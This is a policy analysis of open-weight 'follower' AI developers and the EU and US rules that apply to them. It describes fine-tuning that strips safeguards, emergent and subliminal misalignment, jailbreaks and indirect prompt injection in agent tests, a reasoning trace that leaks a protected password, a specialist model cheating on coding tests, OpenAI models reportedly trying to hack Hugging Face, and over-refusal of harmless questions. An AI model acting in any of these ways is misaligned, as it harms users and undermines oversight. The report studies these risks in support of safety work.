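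Moonshot's two releases show how quickly a gain can disappear. If K3's weights came out on the planned date of 27 July, K3.1 Pro's followed 100 days later. By then K3 would have been 195 days behind the frontier, while K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so Moonshot had added 131 days of frontier progress in 100 days, though it may have started work on K3.1 Pro before it published K3. By 3 December the lag had grown back to 93 days, almost the same as K3's lag at release.

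### Whether hacking skill comes with it

A follower could in principle improve at coding and office work without getting better at cyberattacks. Kimi K3's results in July appeared to fit this pattern. SCSP put it within five points of Claude Fable 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a gap of about four months of progress. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, the leading American models averaged 76.2% and K3 scored 32.2%. UK AISI and CAISI found that K3 did not reach the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading models reached it on an average of 20.

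Distillation may explain the gap. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent tasks, since Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests. K3 would then have had few examples of exploits to learn from. This is a guess, and it assumes that Moonshot distilled Claude, which Moonshot denies. The same gap would appear if the American companies had done more reinforcement learning on security tasks. According to *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distilled models also tend to do worse on unusual tasks than their benchmark scores suggest. If that is right, the ordinary lag figures understate how far followers trail, especially in areas that few people test.

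K3.1 Pro is evidence on the other side. Moonshot reported that its model became steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities as reinforcement learning and the other late stages of training grew. It attributed the improvement to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Much of the skill seems to have come with ordinary coding data, though Maier goes a little too far in concluding that nobody trained the model to hack on purpose, since some of the reinforcement learning tasks were about security. A Gulf developer that wanted only a better programming assistant could therefore end up with a better hacking tool as well.

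Moonshot then removed the security-related data from both sources and trained a version for open release. In its internal test, a model gets the source code and compiled version of a program such as the Linux kernel, plus a short hint, and has three attempts to take control of the program. The unfiltered version succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks and the filtered one on 81.0%. Nobody outside the company has verified these figures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, and they cannot be compared with the ExploitBench scores. Even so, filtering lowered the success rate by only about a tenth, and the released version was still better at this than K3.

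Test scores can also understate what skilled people do with a weaker model. Lawfare, a publication on national security and law, reported that vulnerability researchers were getting better at using open-weight models that trail the frontier to find bugs.

Biology is much harder to judge. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models, but this doesn't show whether the model's answers would help anyone. AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results. Less skill may carry over in biology, since K2-V2 and DeepSeek's smaller students picked up far more mathematics than factual knowledge. A developer that trains a base model on code and mathematics would probably add little biological knowledge, but the resulting model would still inherit whatever the base already had.

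### What changes if the base is already public

Anyone who wants to misuse a follower's model could also download its base, so the follower adds risk only to the extent that its model is better than the best one that person could already get. K2 Horizon probably added almost nothing to what a hacker can do, because stronger open-weight models were available when it came out. The same is true of any follower in the first two rows of the lag table.

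A criminal group or a government could easily afford to run Kimi K3 without a Gulf company hosting it. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, or the memory of about 18 H100 chips. Renting those chips at $2.50 an hour each would cost $45 an hour, which is too much for casual use.

A follower can matter more when it makes a capability cheaper or easier to run. On tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $12.50 per task with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Small derived models also run on hardware that people own. A Gulf cloud company could offer a large open model to customers who would never rent chips, though Moonshot's licence may require its agreement first. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* notes that internal use is exempt. If the company kept the model on its own servers,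 it could at least monitor customers and close accounts, which it could not do if it published the weights.

Moonshot has used a version of the counterfactual argument to defend its release of K3.1 Pro. It says it does not want to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that the model is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The strength of this defence depends on the baseline. The closed models came with safeguards, monitoring and the possibility of a ban, whereas K3.1 Pro's users can remove its safeguards and Moonshot cannot withdraw the copies. K3.1 Pro added something to what people could already use without supervision.

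The lag also gives defenders time. AISI describes it as a window in which people with access to the strongest closed models can fix weaknesses before similar skills become available without the same safeguards. An open release that arrives three months after the frontier, rather than seven, shortens that window by four months, while a second open release at the same level shortens it very little further.

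The four-step argument therefore applies to companies that set the open-weight frontier, so far mostly Chinese laboratories with skilled teams. No Gulf developer has done that. But if the best Chinese weights stopped coming, a Gulf developer that had kept improving the last ones could have the strongest downloadable model without any great improvement in its own abilities. In October, China proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. The draft is open for comment and may not cover general models.

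### The case for more followers

People who want more developers near the frontier see the same spread as an advantage. Most governments now have to choose between American and Chinese models, and a capable Gulf developer would give them another supplier. Sequoia Capital argues that a government that only adapts downloaded models still depends on the next release. The Abu Dhabi institute has pre-trained its own base model, so a halt in foreign releases would slow its work but not end it.

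Open models also help research and defence. AISI says some safety research requires access to the weights, including work by its own Model Transparency team. Organisations can run an open model without sending their data to its developer, and nobody else can change it or switch it off. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used some of them to defend itself when OpenAI's models tried to hack into it in July. Moonshot says open models also let people check old software that rarely gets a security review. If a follower publishes its data and training code as well as its weights, researchers can also study how its model acquired a dangerous skill. Most Chinese open-weight releases don't allow that, but the Abu Dhabi institute has promised to publish all three for K2 Horizon.

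These benefits require good models but not frontier ones, so a developer that stays six or nine months behind can still provide them, though it would not help spread the frontier itself. Epoch AI points out that copying and distillation mainly help a laboratory catch up, and that only better methods or data of its own could take it past the leaders. Catching up makes overtaking them easier, but the leaders can also copy whatever an open developer publishes. Compute-rich followers may therefore still depend on others for new ideas long after they no longer need their weights.

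### Shorter leads and the pressure to hurry

Followers might also make the frontier more dangerous, even if they never release anything dangerous themselves, by pressuring the leaders to rush safety work. Testing a model for dangerous capabilities and fixing what the tests find take time. A company whose nearest follower is nine months behind can spend three extra months on this and keep most of its lead. If the follower is three months behind, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was in early December, the same delay could erase the whole lead.

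It is hard to measure how much pressure followers add, because the leaders already compete with each other. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models between 9 and 18 November. A company that delayed for three months would lose its place to one of the other two before any follower caught up. Followers probably matter more for prices. If an open-weight model can do what last year's leading models did at a small fraction of the cost, a leading company has to keep releasing better models to justify what it charges. It therefore has a commercial reason to hurry even if no follower ever overtakes it.

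If the leading companies slowed down together, followers could keep closing the gap for a while by copying methods and training on the leaders' existing models. Once they had caught up, they would need original research to go further, which is the main weakness of developers with many chips and few researchers. A joint slowdown of three months would therefore carry less risk of such developers overtaking the leaders than the size of the gap suggests. The risk would be greater from Moonshot or DeepSeek, which have researchers who could continue on their own.

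## What safety behaviour a derived model keeps, and what it loses

A derived model keeps some of the way its base model or teacher responds to dangerous requests, so a follower starts from whatever safety work the original developer did or skipped.

A derived model can inherit safety behaviour from its base or its teacher. This includes refusing harmful requests, being honest about what it does not know, and staying within the instructions of the people it works for. The behaviour is stored in the parameters, so it comes with downloaded weights, and a student can learn some of it from a teacher's text.

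Other safeguards run outside the model. Companies such as Anthropic screen requests and answers with classifiers (separate programs that flag dangerous content), watch accounts for signs of misuse and check who their customers are. Downloaded weights and copied answers include none of this. A developer that serves a derived model has to build its own classifiers and monitoring, and if it publishes the weights, it cannot make others use these safeguards.

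### What further training does to refusals

Developers do most of the work of teaching a model to refuse harmful requests in the last stages of training. Any later training adjusts the same parameters, and training on mathematics problems, for example, doesn't reinforce refusal. The resulting loss of refusals resembles catastrophic forgetting, which the ALLaM team tried to prevent by mixing English text into its Arabic data.

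In October 2023, researchers at Princeton University and other institutions showed that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour by accident. Chat models fine-tuned on ordinary, harmless instruction data complied with more harmful requests than before. Fine-tuning on deliberately harmful examples had a larger effect.

Later work found that fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples can change a model's behaviour far outside their subject, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In the best-known case, from 2025, a model fine-tuned only to write insecure code endorsed extremist politics and rule by AI in unrelated conversations. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) studied where this misalignment spreads. It combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice,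 tutoring, critique and summaries) to make 12 training sets, fine-tuned open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers from one set, and tested them on all 12.

Harmful behaviour spread more readily to the same task on another topic than to another task on the same topic. For example, a model trained on bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a harmful medical summary. A developer that adapts a model to give medical advice and tests it only on medicine could miss bad advice on other topics. But the training answers were deliberately harmful, so the experiment doesn't measure how much damage a developer causes by training a model in Arabic or mathematics in good faith.

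K2 Think is an example of good-faith further training: the Abu Dhabi institute built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B to reason better. The institute later tested K2 Think and its own K2-V2 on the same 58 safety datasets, and *K2-V2* reports that the newer model did better in every category. This suggests that K2 Think's safety behaviour was relatively weak. It does not show that the further training weakened it, because the comparison has no scores for Qwen2.5-32B, whose safety behaviour may already have been weak.

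Soon after K2 Think launched in September 2025, the security company Adversa AI reported a different weakness. It said it had bypassed the model's safeguards with help from the reasoning that the model displayed. Alibaba had not tuned the base model for reasoning, so this weakness probably came with the reasoning ability that the institute added. New abilities can create situations that the base model's safety training never covered, even if the derived model still refuses everything the base model refused.

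### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation transfers behaviour most obviously through the text the teacher model generates. If the teacher refuses some requests and those refusals stay in the training data, the student learns to refuse too. But developers usually ask the teacher for solutions to mathematics and coding problems, so the data probably contains few refusals.

In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported a stranger kind of transfer, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

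1. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about the animal.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names the teacher's more often than before.

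Students trained on numbers, code or reasoning traces from a misaligned teacher also became misaligned, even though the researchers had filtered the data.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and the student shared a base model. They argue that when two models start from the same parameters, a training step that brings the student's outputs closer to the teacher's also moves its parameters towards the teacher's, whatever the text is about. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) gives a more specific account, in which the student mainly learns a single direction in its internal activations. Adding that direction to the untrained model reproduces the trait, and removing it from the student suppresses the trait.

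Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original parameters unchanged. The trait passed on best when the add-on was intermediate in size, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a Qwen model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt.

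Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute part of this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They found that the trait still passed from teacher to student when they trained all the parameters of Pythia-160M, a small open research model. They also tested whether the teacher and student must share a starting point, using pairs of models that differed in their initial random weights, the order of their training data, or both. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal rose above that of every control student, and the median gain in those runs.

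| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

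The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting model, but it is much weaker. The last column includes only successful runs, so the typical gain between unrelated models is even smaller. All these models are tiny by current standards, and a favourite animal is a much simpler trait than a willingness to help with cyberattacks.

Askin and colleagues tested misalignment, a more worrying trait, on larger models. They deliberately misaligned a teacher and distilled it into students that started from the same aligned model, using only harmless questions. The students became misaligned even with on-policy distillation, in which a student trains only on text it wrote itself, and the effect was stronger than when they trained on the teacher's answers. Filtering the teacher's text therefore cannot solve the problem in on-policy distillation.

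### Which followers this affects

The hidden channel should be weak for most of the borrowing by Gulf developers described so far. The Qatari team trained a Gemma model on reasoning traces from Qwen. K2-V2 was trained from scratch, mostly on natural text, and Qwen and GPT-OSS generated much of its later reasoning data. In both cases the teacher and student came from different families. The same would be true if a Chinese laboratory had trained its own model on Claude's answers.

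The risk is greater inside a developer's own projects. Multi-teacher distillation works best when the specialists and the student derive from the same model, but hidden traits also pass most easily between such models. The institute used this method on the smallest K2 Horizon model. If one specialist had learned to cheat on its coding tests, the merged model could learn to cheat too, even from harmless exercises.

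It can also happen by accident. Most new adaptations of open models start from Qwen, so a developer that downloads a popular base model and a popular teacher may get two closely related models. Checking where both came from takes almost no effort.

Testing the student for one suspected trait is less reliable. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that in tests with 30 colour preferences, students also picked up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own preference. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method for a developer that doesn't know which trait to look for. The teacher generates several datasets for different tasks, and the developer fine-tunes a fresh copy of the base on each. The parameter changes differ with the skill each dataset teaches, but the hidden trait pushes all of them in nearly the same direction,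 so the developer can look for what they have in common. This suits a developer with plenty of chips, because it replaces a researcher's guess about the trait with extra training runs.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes another check, which identifies a trait from the student's LoRA adapter alone. This could help an outsider who has the weights but not the training records.

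### What the K2 models do when tested

The institute tested K2-V2 on 14,700 questions from 72 datasets, and 86.4% of its responses were good. The model scored above 95% on most kinds of risk and above 97% on chemistry and biology, but 89.8% on privacy.

K2-V2 refused too often, scoring 0.11 out of 1 on OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python program. More than half of the datasets on which it scored poorly tested jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, even though the institute had trained it on examples of resisting them. It also revealed its system prompt easily, because the institute does not conceal such prompts and had not trained the model to protect them.

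The institute also compared the model's reasoning with its final answers, which is relevant to Adversa AI's earlier finding about K2 Think. In one test, the model had to keep a password secret. Sometimes its answer did so, but its reasoning contained the password. The institute saw similar problems in several closed models. A company can limit the damage by hiding or summarising its model's reasoning, but this safeguard is outside the weights, so a user of an open model sees all of the reasoning.

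When K2 Horizon came out in September 2026, neither MBZUAI's announcement nor IFM's page for the largest model included safety results. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reported them in November, about two months after the weights became public. IFM gave the largest model and K2-V2 nearly the same chat tests, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra as the judge. Higher scores are better in every row, so a high over-refusal score means the model answers harmless questions.

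| Chat tests | K2-V2 | K2 Horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 0.967 | 0.918 |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 0.911 | 0.828 |
| Over-refusal | 0.637 | 0.800 |
| Average of all tests | 0.901 | 0.901 |

K2 Horizon has the same average as the older model, but it answers more harmless questions and resists attacks less well. Among the direct harms, it was weakest at refusing to help with cyberattacks. It still wrongly refuses about half of the hardest harmless questions.

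### Refusing in words and refusing in actions

The institute also tested K2 Horizon as an agent, with access to files, code and a browser inside a sealed environment. Of the 311 tasks, 254 were harmful. In some, the user stated the harmful aim openly. Others used indirect prompt injection, in which the user asks for something innocent but a web page or file that the model reads contains hostile instructions. GPT-4o, used as a judge, reviewed everything the agent did on these tasks to assess whether it had given usable help towards the harmful aim. People graded another 20 harmful tasks, in which the requests escalated over several turns. The institute ran the same tests on three Chinese open-weight models.

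| Agent tests | K2 Horizon | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused an open harmful request completely | 58.2% | 71.6% | 69.6% | 58.8% |
| Gave no usable help after an open harmful request | 66.0% | 77.3% | 74.7% | 65.5% |
| Gave no usable help after indirect prompt injection | 37.5% | 55.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Gave no usable help, all harmful tasks | 58.3% | 71.6% | 65.4% | 58.7% |
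| Completed a harmless task | 86.0% | 77.2% | 89.5% | 86.0% |

In chat, K2 Horizon scored 0.976 on refusing harmful requests. As an agent, it completely refused only 58% of openly harmful requests and just one of the 40 tasks with hidden instructions. It did worst when the harm lay in an action rather than in the wording. It refused 30% of harmful file-system tasks, against 85% for GLM-5.2. The institute calls this shallow safety because the model reacts to the vocabulary of an attack rather than to what its actions would do.

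A follower that trains an open chat model to use tools should expect the same problem, because refusals learned in conversation only partly carry over to actions. K2 Horizon's post-training is an example of how easily a developer can put skill ahead of safety. The institute used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, none of them for safety. They covered search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining where appropriate.

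Weak models can also look safer than they are. The 32-billion-parameter K2 Horizon avoided giving usable help on 59.1% of harmful tasks, slightly more than the largest model, but it completed only 66.7% of the harmless ones. On some of the harmful tasks, it failed to operate the tools rather than refusing. If a follower makes such a model more competent without changing when it refuses, some attacks that used to fail will succeed.

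The institute considers the three largest models viable for chat, provided they are tested for the particular use and have external safeguards. For agents it supports only limited use, with a person approving consequential actions and tight restrictions on files and code. It does not support unattended use of a model of any size.

### Testing the claim that distilled models lack safeguards

Anthropic argues that models built by distilling American ones without permission lack the safeguards of the originals. Every model that anyone can download lacks safeguards outside the weights, whether or not its developer used distillation.

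The claim about the model's own behaviour is easier to test, because the agent tests included Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose developers Anthropic accused in February. Both clearly have some safety training, and both fully refused more of the harmful tasks than K2 Horizon did. GLM-5.2 was the safest of the four on every kind of harmful task, but it is weaker evidence, because it came out in June and the requests that Anthropic attributes to its developer, Z.ai, date from June and July. The agent tests ran each task only once, so part of Kimi K3's overall lead over K2 Horizon, 18 tasks out of 254, may be chance. GLM-5.2's lead of 34 tasks is harder to explain by chance. In the chat tests, Kimi K3 scored 0.975 on safety over several turns of conversation, and K2 Horizon scored 0.970.

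These results don't show that the accused models behave as safely as Claude or GPT, because the tests included no closed American models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, which is evidence of a gap in at least one dangerous field. But this finding doesn't show that distillation caused the gap, because a laboratory that never distilled anything could also spend less on safety training. SCSP similarly notes that benchmark scores can't be used to separate a Chinese laboratory's own progress in capability from what it gained by distilling.

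The evidence supports only the narrower claim that the accused models refuse, though possibly less than American models in some fields, and that nobody can enforce the outer safeguards on a downloaded copy. Those safeguards are equally unenforceable on downloaded copies of K2 Horizon, whose developer nobody has accused.

### How cheaply a follower can add good behaviour

A follower that can copy skill can also copy good behaviour. Askin and colleagues fine-tuned their misaligned models on good answers from just one of the 12 sets. In most cases this cut the rate of harmful behaviour to nearly zero, whichever set had caused the misalignment. Distilling from an aligned teacher also restored good behaviour.

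Each set had 4,100 training questions. If each question and answer came to 1,000 tokens, which is a guess, one pass over a set with a 32-billion-parameter model would take

6 × 3.2×10¹⁰ × 4.1×10⁶ ≈ 7.9×10¹⁷ FLOP

or less than an hour on a single H800 at a quarter of its peak speed. Compute is no excuse for leaving this out. The repaired models had been well behaved before the researchers damaged them, however, so the training may have revived old behaviour. Teaching a base that never had it could take more.

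Some followers do add such training. K2-V2 had no refusals to inherit, and the institute added them along with the jailbreak examples. K2 Horizon also does well on one measure of honesty, which is how often a model that lacks the right answer avoids inventing one. IFM lists 74.7% for K2 Horizon, 61% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. However, K2 Horizon answered far fewer questions correctly, and a model that often declines to answer scores well on this measure while being less useful.

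A local developer may also notice risks that foreign ones miss. K2 Horizon refused 99.5% of harmful requests about Emirati institutions and public figures, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each refused 96%. K2 Horizon declined only 12% of leading questions about controversial Emirati subjects, and 71% of its answers were fully neutral. The institute designed these tests itself and belongs to an Emirati state university, so an outside team should check what it counts as harmful and as neutral.

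Safety training mostly depends on people with the judgement to decide what the model should refuse, notice when it also refuses harmless questions, and keep looking for attacks that still work. K2-V2 and K2 Horizon show how hard it is to balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones, since the institute improved one and made the other worse. A developer with few researchers can quickly copy a teacher model's refusals but may have nobody who can tell whether they work.

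Published data lets outsiders do some of the checking. LLM360 lists the fine-tuning data and filtering rules for K2-V2 as public, so a researcher can look for the examples behind a refusal. The institute's K2 Horizon release includes 21.6 terabytes of training data and 380 saved versions of the six models from every stage of training. For mid-training and post-training, the stages that set most of a model's safety behaviour, the release includes the programs that generate the data but not the data itself. Outsiders can still run the same safety tests on successive versions to see where refusals appear or weaken, which they cannot do with most open-weight models.

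### What remains unmeasured

The most useful missing comparison is between a Gulf model and its base model. Running K2 Think and its base, Qwen2.5-32B, through the same 58 datasets would show how much safety behaviour the institute's training removed or added. Both sets of weights are public, so the test needs no cooperation from either developer.

The lack of testing for dangerous knowledge is a larger gap. The institute's K2 Horizon tests did not cover deception, persuasion, or whether the model could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. K2-V2's high safety scores in chemistry and biology don't fill this gap, because they measure how often the model responds safely to standard questions. They show little about how much its unsafe answers would help an attacker.

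The chat tests also used fixed prompts, so no attacker adapted to the model's replies, and the institute warns that this probably makes its scores optimistic. The institute ran all these K2-V2 and K2 Horizon tests on its own models, with judges made by OpenAI. An outside team could repeat them with attackers who adapt and include a closed American model to test Anthropic's claim directly.

The main unknown about hidden traits is scale. The largest students in the experiments by Askin and colleagues had 14 billion parameters, while the largest K2 Horizon has 375 billion. Most experiments also used a single teacher. What developers do is closer to mixing several teachers, some related to the student and some not, whose traits might cancel out or reinforce each other. A compute-rich developer could test such a mixture with its own specialists before merging them.

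## Who must test a derived model: company commitments and law

At least two developers could be responsible for testing a derived model. The upstream developer trained the base model or the teacher. The downstream developer trained that model further, or trained a student on its answers, and released the result. The upstream developer can test only its own model and seldom knows what others will do with it. The downstream developer has the final model but may have nobody who can design a test for dangerous capabilities. The tests of K2 Horizon, for example, did not cover whether it could help someone make weapons.

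### What the followers have promised

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Two were from Abu Dhabi, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, which built Falcon-40B. According to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit, the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. *UAE developers join Google and Microsoft in global AI safety pledge* (Stickings, 2024) reported that they also promised to publish safety guidelines before the next summit, in France, and to say which risks they would consider intolerable.

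G42 met the deadline. Aletihad's *G42 publishes its Frontier AI Safety Framework* (2025) dates the document to 6 February 2025, a few days before the French summit. G42 says it worked on the framework with METR and with SaferAI, another organisation that assesses AI risk. The framework sets capability thresholds and covers cyber, biological and autonomy risks. G42 also promises regular internal audits and annual external reviews under a board of its executives, according to Finance Middle East's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 unveils AI safety framework*. There seems to be no later public version. On that timetable the first external review was due by February 2026, but the promise to hold reviews does not commit G42 to publishing them.

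The framework also leaves unclear whether it covers models built by G42's partners. Seven months after publishing it, G42 launched K2 Think with the university institute, which had built the model from Alibaba's weights. G42 had signed the Seoul commitments, but neither the university nor Alibaba was among the 16 original signatories. If G42 treats such a model as its partner's, G42's promises may not cover it.

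The Technology Innovation Institute is a clearer case. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists 12 companies that had published a safety policy by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The institute is not one of them, and neither are five other original signatories, including Z.ai (listed at Seoul as Zhipu), which makes GLM-5.2. A follower that builds on GLM therefore cannot count on Z.ai having published such a policy.

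Humain and the institute behind K2 were both launched in May 2025, a year after the Seoul commitments, and neither is on METR's list. The K2 institute has still published a good deal about how its models respond to harmful requests, including their weaknesses. A safety framework would add a rule, set in advance, for what happens if a test goes badly.

The Seoul commitments define frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so even a signatory could claim that it has no frontier models to test if it is six months behind.

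### How the EU counts a modified model

The European Union's AI Act applies to developers outside Europe, such as a Gulf company, if they commercially offer a model in the EU, whether through an API or as a free download, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission generally treats a model that can produce language as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP. The provider, the organisation legally responsible for the model, must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open releases are exempt from the documentation duty if they meet certain conditions.

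The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The largest K2 Horizon model activates 23 billion parameters per token, so by the rule of thumb its training would reach 10²⁵ FLOP only after about 72 trillion tokens, nearly five times as many as K2-V2 was trained on.

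A company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Take a base trained with 2×10²⁵ FLOP. The limit is

2×10²⁵ / 3 ≈ 6.7×10²⁴ FLOP

A follower that adds 5×10²⁴ FLOP, about a week of computing on 35,000 chips, stays below the threshold. It is therefore not the provider of the new model and has none of a provider's duties to test it. The upstream developer remains responsible for the original model, but people are now using the new one.

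If the follower doesn't know how much compute the base took and cannot estimate it, the limit for a base with systemic risk falls to a third of 10²⁵, or 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, and the same training run crosses it. The follower then becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on all the duties of that status. Whether it must test its model therefore depends partly on whether the base's developer has published its training compute.

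Most followers could at least estimate the base's training compute from its size and training data. The Commission expects providers' own estimates to be accurate to within 30%, but an error of that size can change the result. If the base had really taken 1.4×10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would be 4.7×10²⁴ and the follower would be over it.

The table applies the test to this example and to two of the derived models described earlier.

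| Case | Base's compute (FLOP) | Limit | Follower adds | Is the follower the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 2×10²⁵ | 6.7×10²⁴ | 5×10²⁴ | No |
| Same example, base's compute unknown | Unknown | 3.3×10²⁴ | 5×10²⁴ | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| Cursor's Composer 2 | 5.8×10²⁴ (estimate) | 1.9×10²⁴ | 1.7×10²⁵ (estimate) | Yes, with systemic-risk duties |
| Qatar's Fanar-27B, if its base's compute counts as unknown | Unknown | 3.3×10²² | 2.7×10²² | No |

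Composer 2 has systemic-risk duties although its base was below 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission counts the compute used to train existing weights toward the total for a model built on them. Composer 2's total is about 2.3×10²⁵ FLOP if both estimates are right. Fanar-27B stays just under even the strictest limit for a base without systemic risk. K2 Think would have needed about six trillion more tokens of training to exceed its limit.

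### Gaps in the one-third rule

A relative limit lets followers add a lot of compute if they start from a very large base. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*, an article in a German trade magazine, cites an Austrian regulator's estimate that Meta's open-weight Llama 3 405B took 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train. A follower could therefore add up to a third of that, about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP, without becoming a provider. This is twice the compute used for all of K2-V2's training, and more than the amount above which a new model is presumed risky.

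Another gap lies just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a base model took 9×10²⁴ FLOP to train and a follower adds 2×10²⁴. The total, 1.1×10²⁵, is above the threshold, but the follower added less than a third of the base's training compute, so it is not the provider. The base's maker never crossed the threshold, so on these numbers nobody has to assess the systemic risk of the finished model.

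The European Commission could still act in such a case. The one-third test is only indicative, so a smaller modification could count if it changed the model significantly, and the guidelines don't bind the EU's Court of Justice. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically above one-third. A follower below that limit would have good reason to think it had no duties as a provider.

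Distillation fits the compute rules worst. The Commission excludes the compute that trained the teacher. For models with systemic risk, it does count the compute that generated the training answers, including discarded drafts, unless the data is public. Suppose a follower distils a model of R1's size into Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B by generating 40 billion tokens and training on the best 4 billion. Generation and training together take about 3.8×10²¹ FLOP. The threshold, a third of the base model's compute, is 300 times higher. That much compute can be enough for a large jump in mathematics, as it was for DeepSeek's R1 students, and the follower would not have to document the resulting model.

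The law also lets the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But it first has to notice the model, and it needs a provider to hold responsible.

The Commission also does not consider the capability standard fixed. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so a provider above 10²⁵ FLOP can try to show that its model is no longer among the most advanced. A developer eight months behind the leaders would have a reasonable argument, even if its model could do things that alarmed regulators when the leading models first did them.

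### Enforcement so far

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the duties on general-purpose models in place (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*).

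The 10²⁵ FLOP threshold may change. According to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026), tens of models would soon pass it, and experts and EU governments wanted it updated, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Followers would be the first to fall below a higher threshold, because their training runs tend to be smaller. K2-V2, at 6.3×10²⁴ FLOP, is already below the current one.

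### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, has a threshold ten times higher. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, counting initial training and later fine-tuning or modification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The 35,000 chips that G42 or Humain may buy would need more than four months to reach that threshold. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is below the threshold, although GPT-5 led Epoch's index when it came out.

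Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists four duties for certain developers: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office, and reporting critical safety incidents. Some of these duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

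Adding up the compute makes even a small modification of a 10²⁶ base another frontier model, which looks stricter on derived models than the EU's one-third rule. But it probably reaches few followers in practice, because the act defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use. A company that adds a little training to someone else's frontier-scale model therefore seems not to qualify. A distilled student has its own training run, and the teacher's compute probably doesn't count towards it.

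The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. It also explicitly covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law, so the act that takes effect on 1 January 2027 may define covered models differently.

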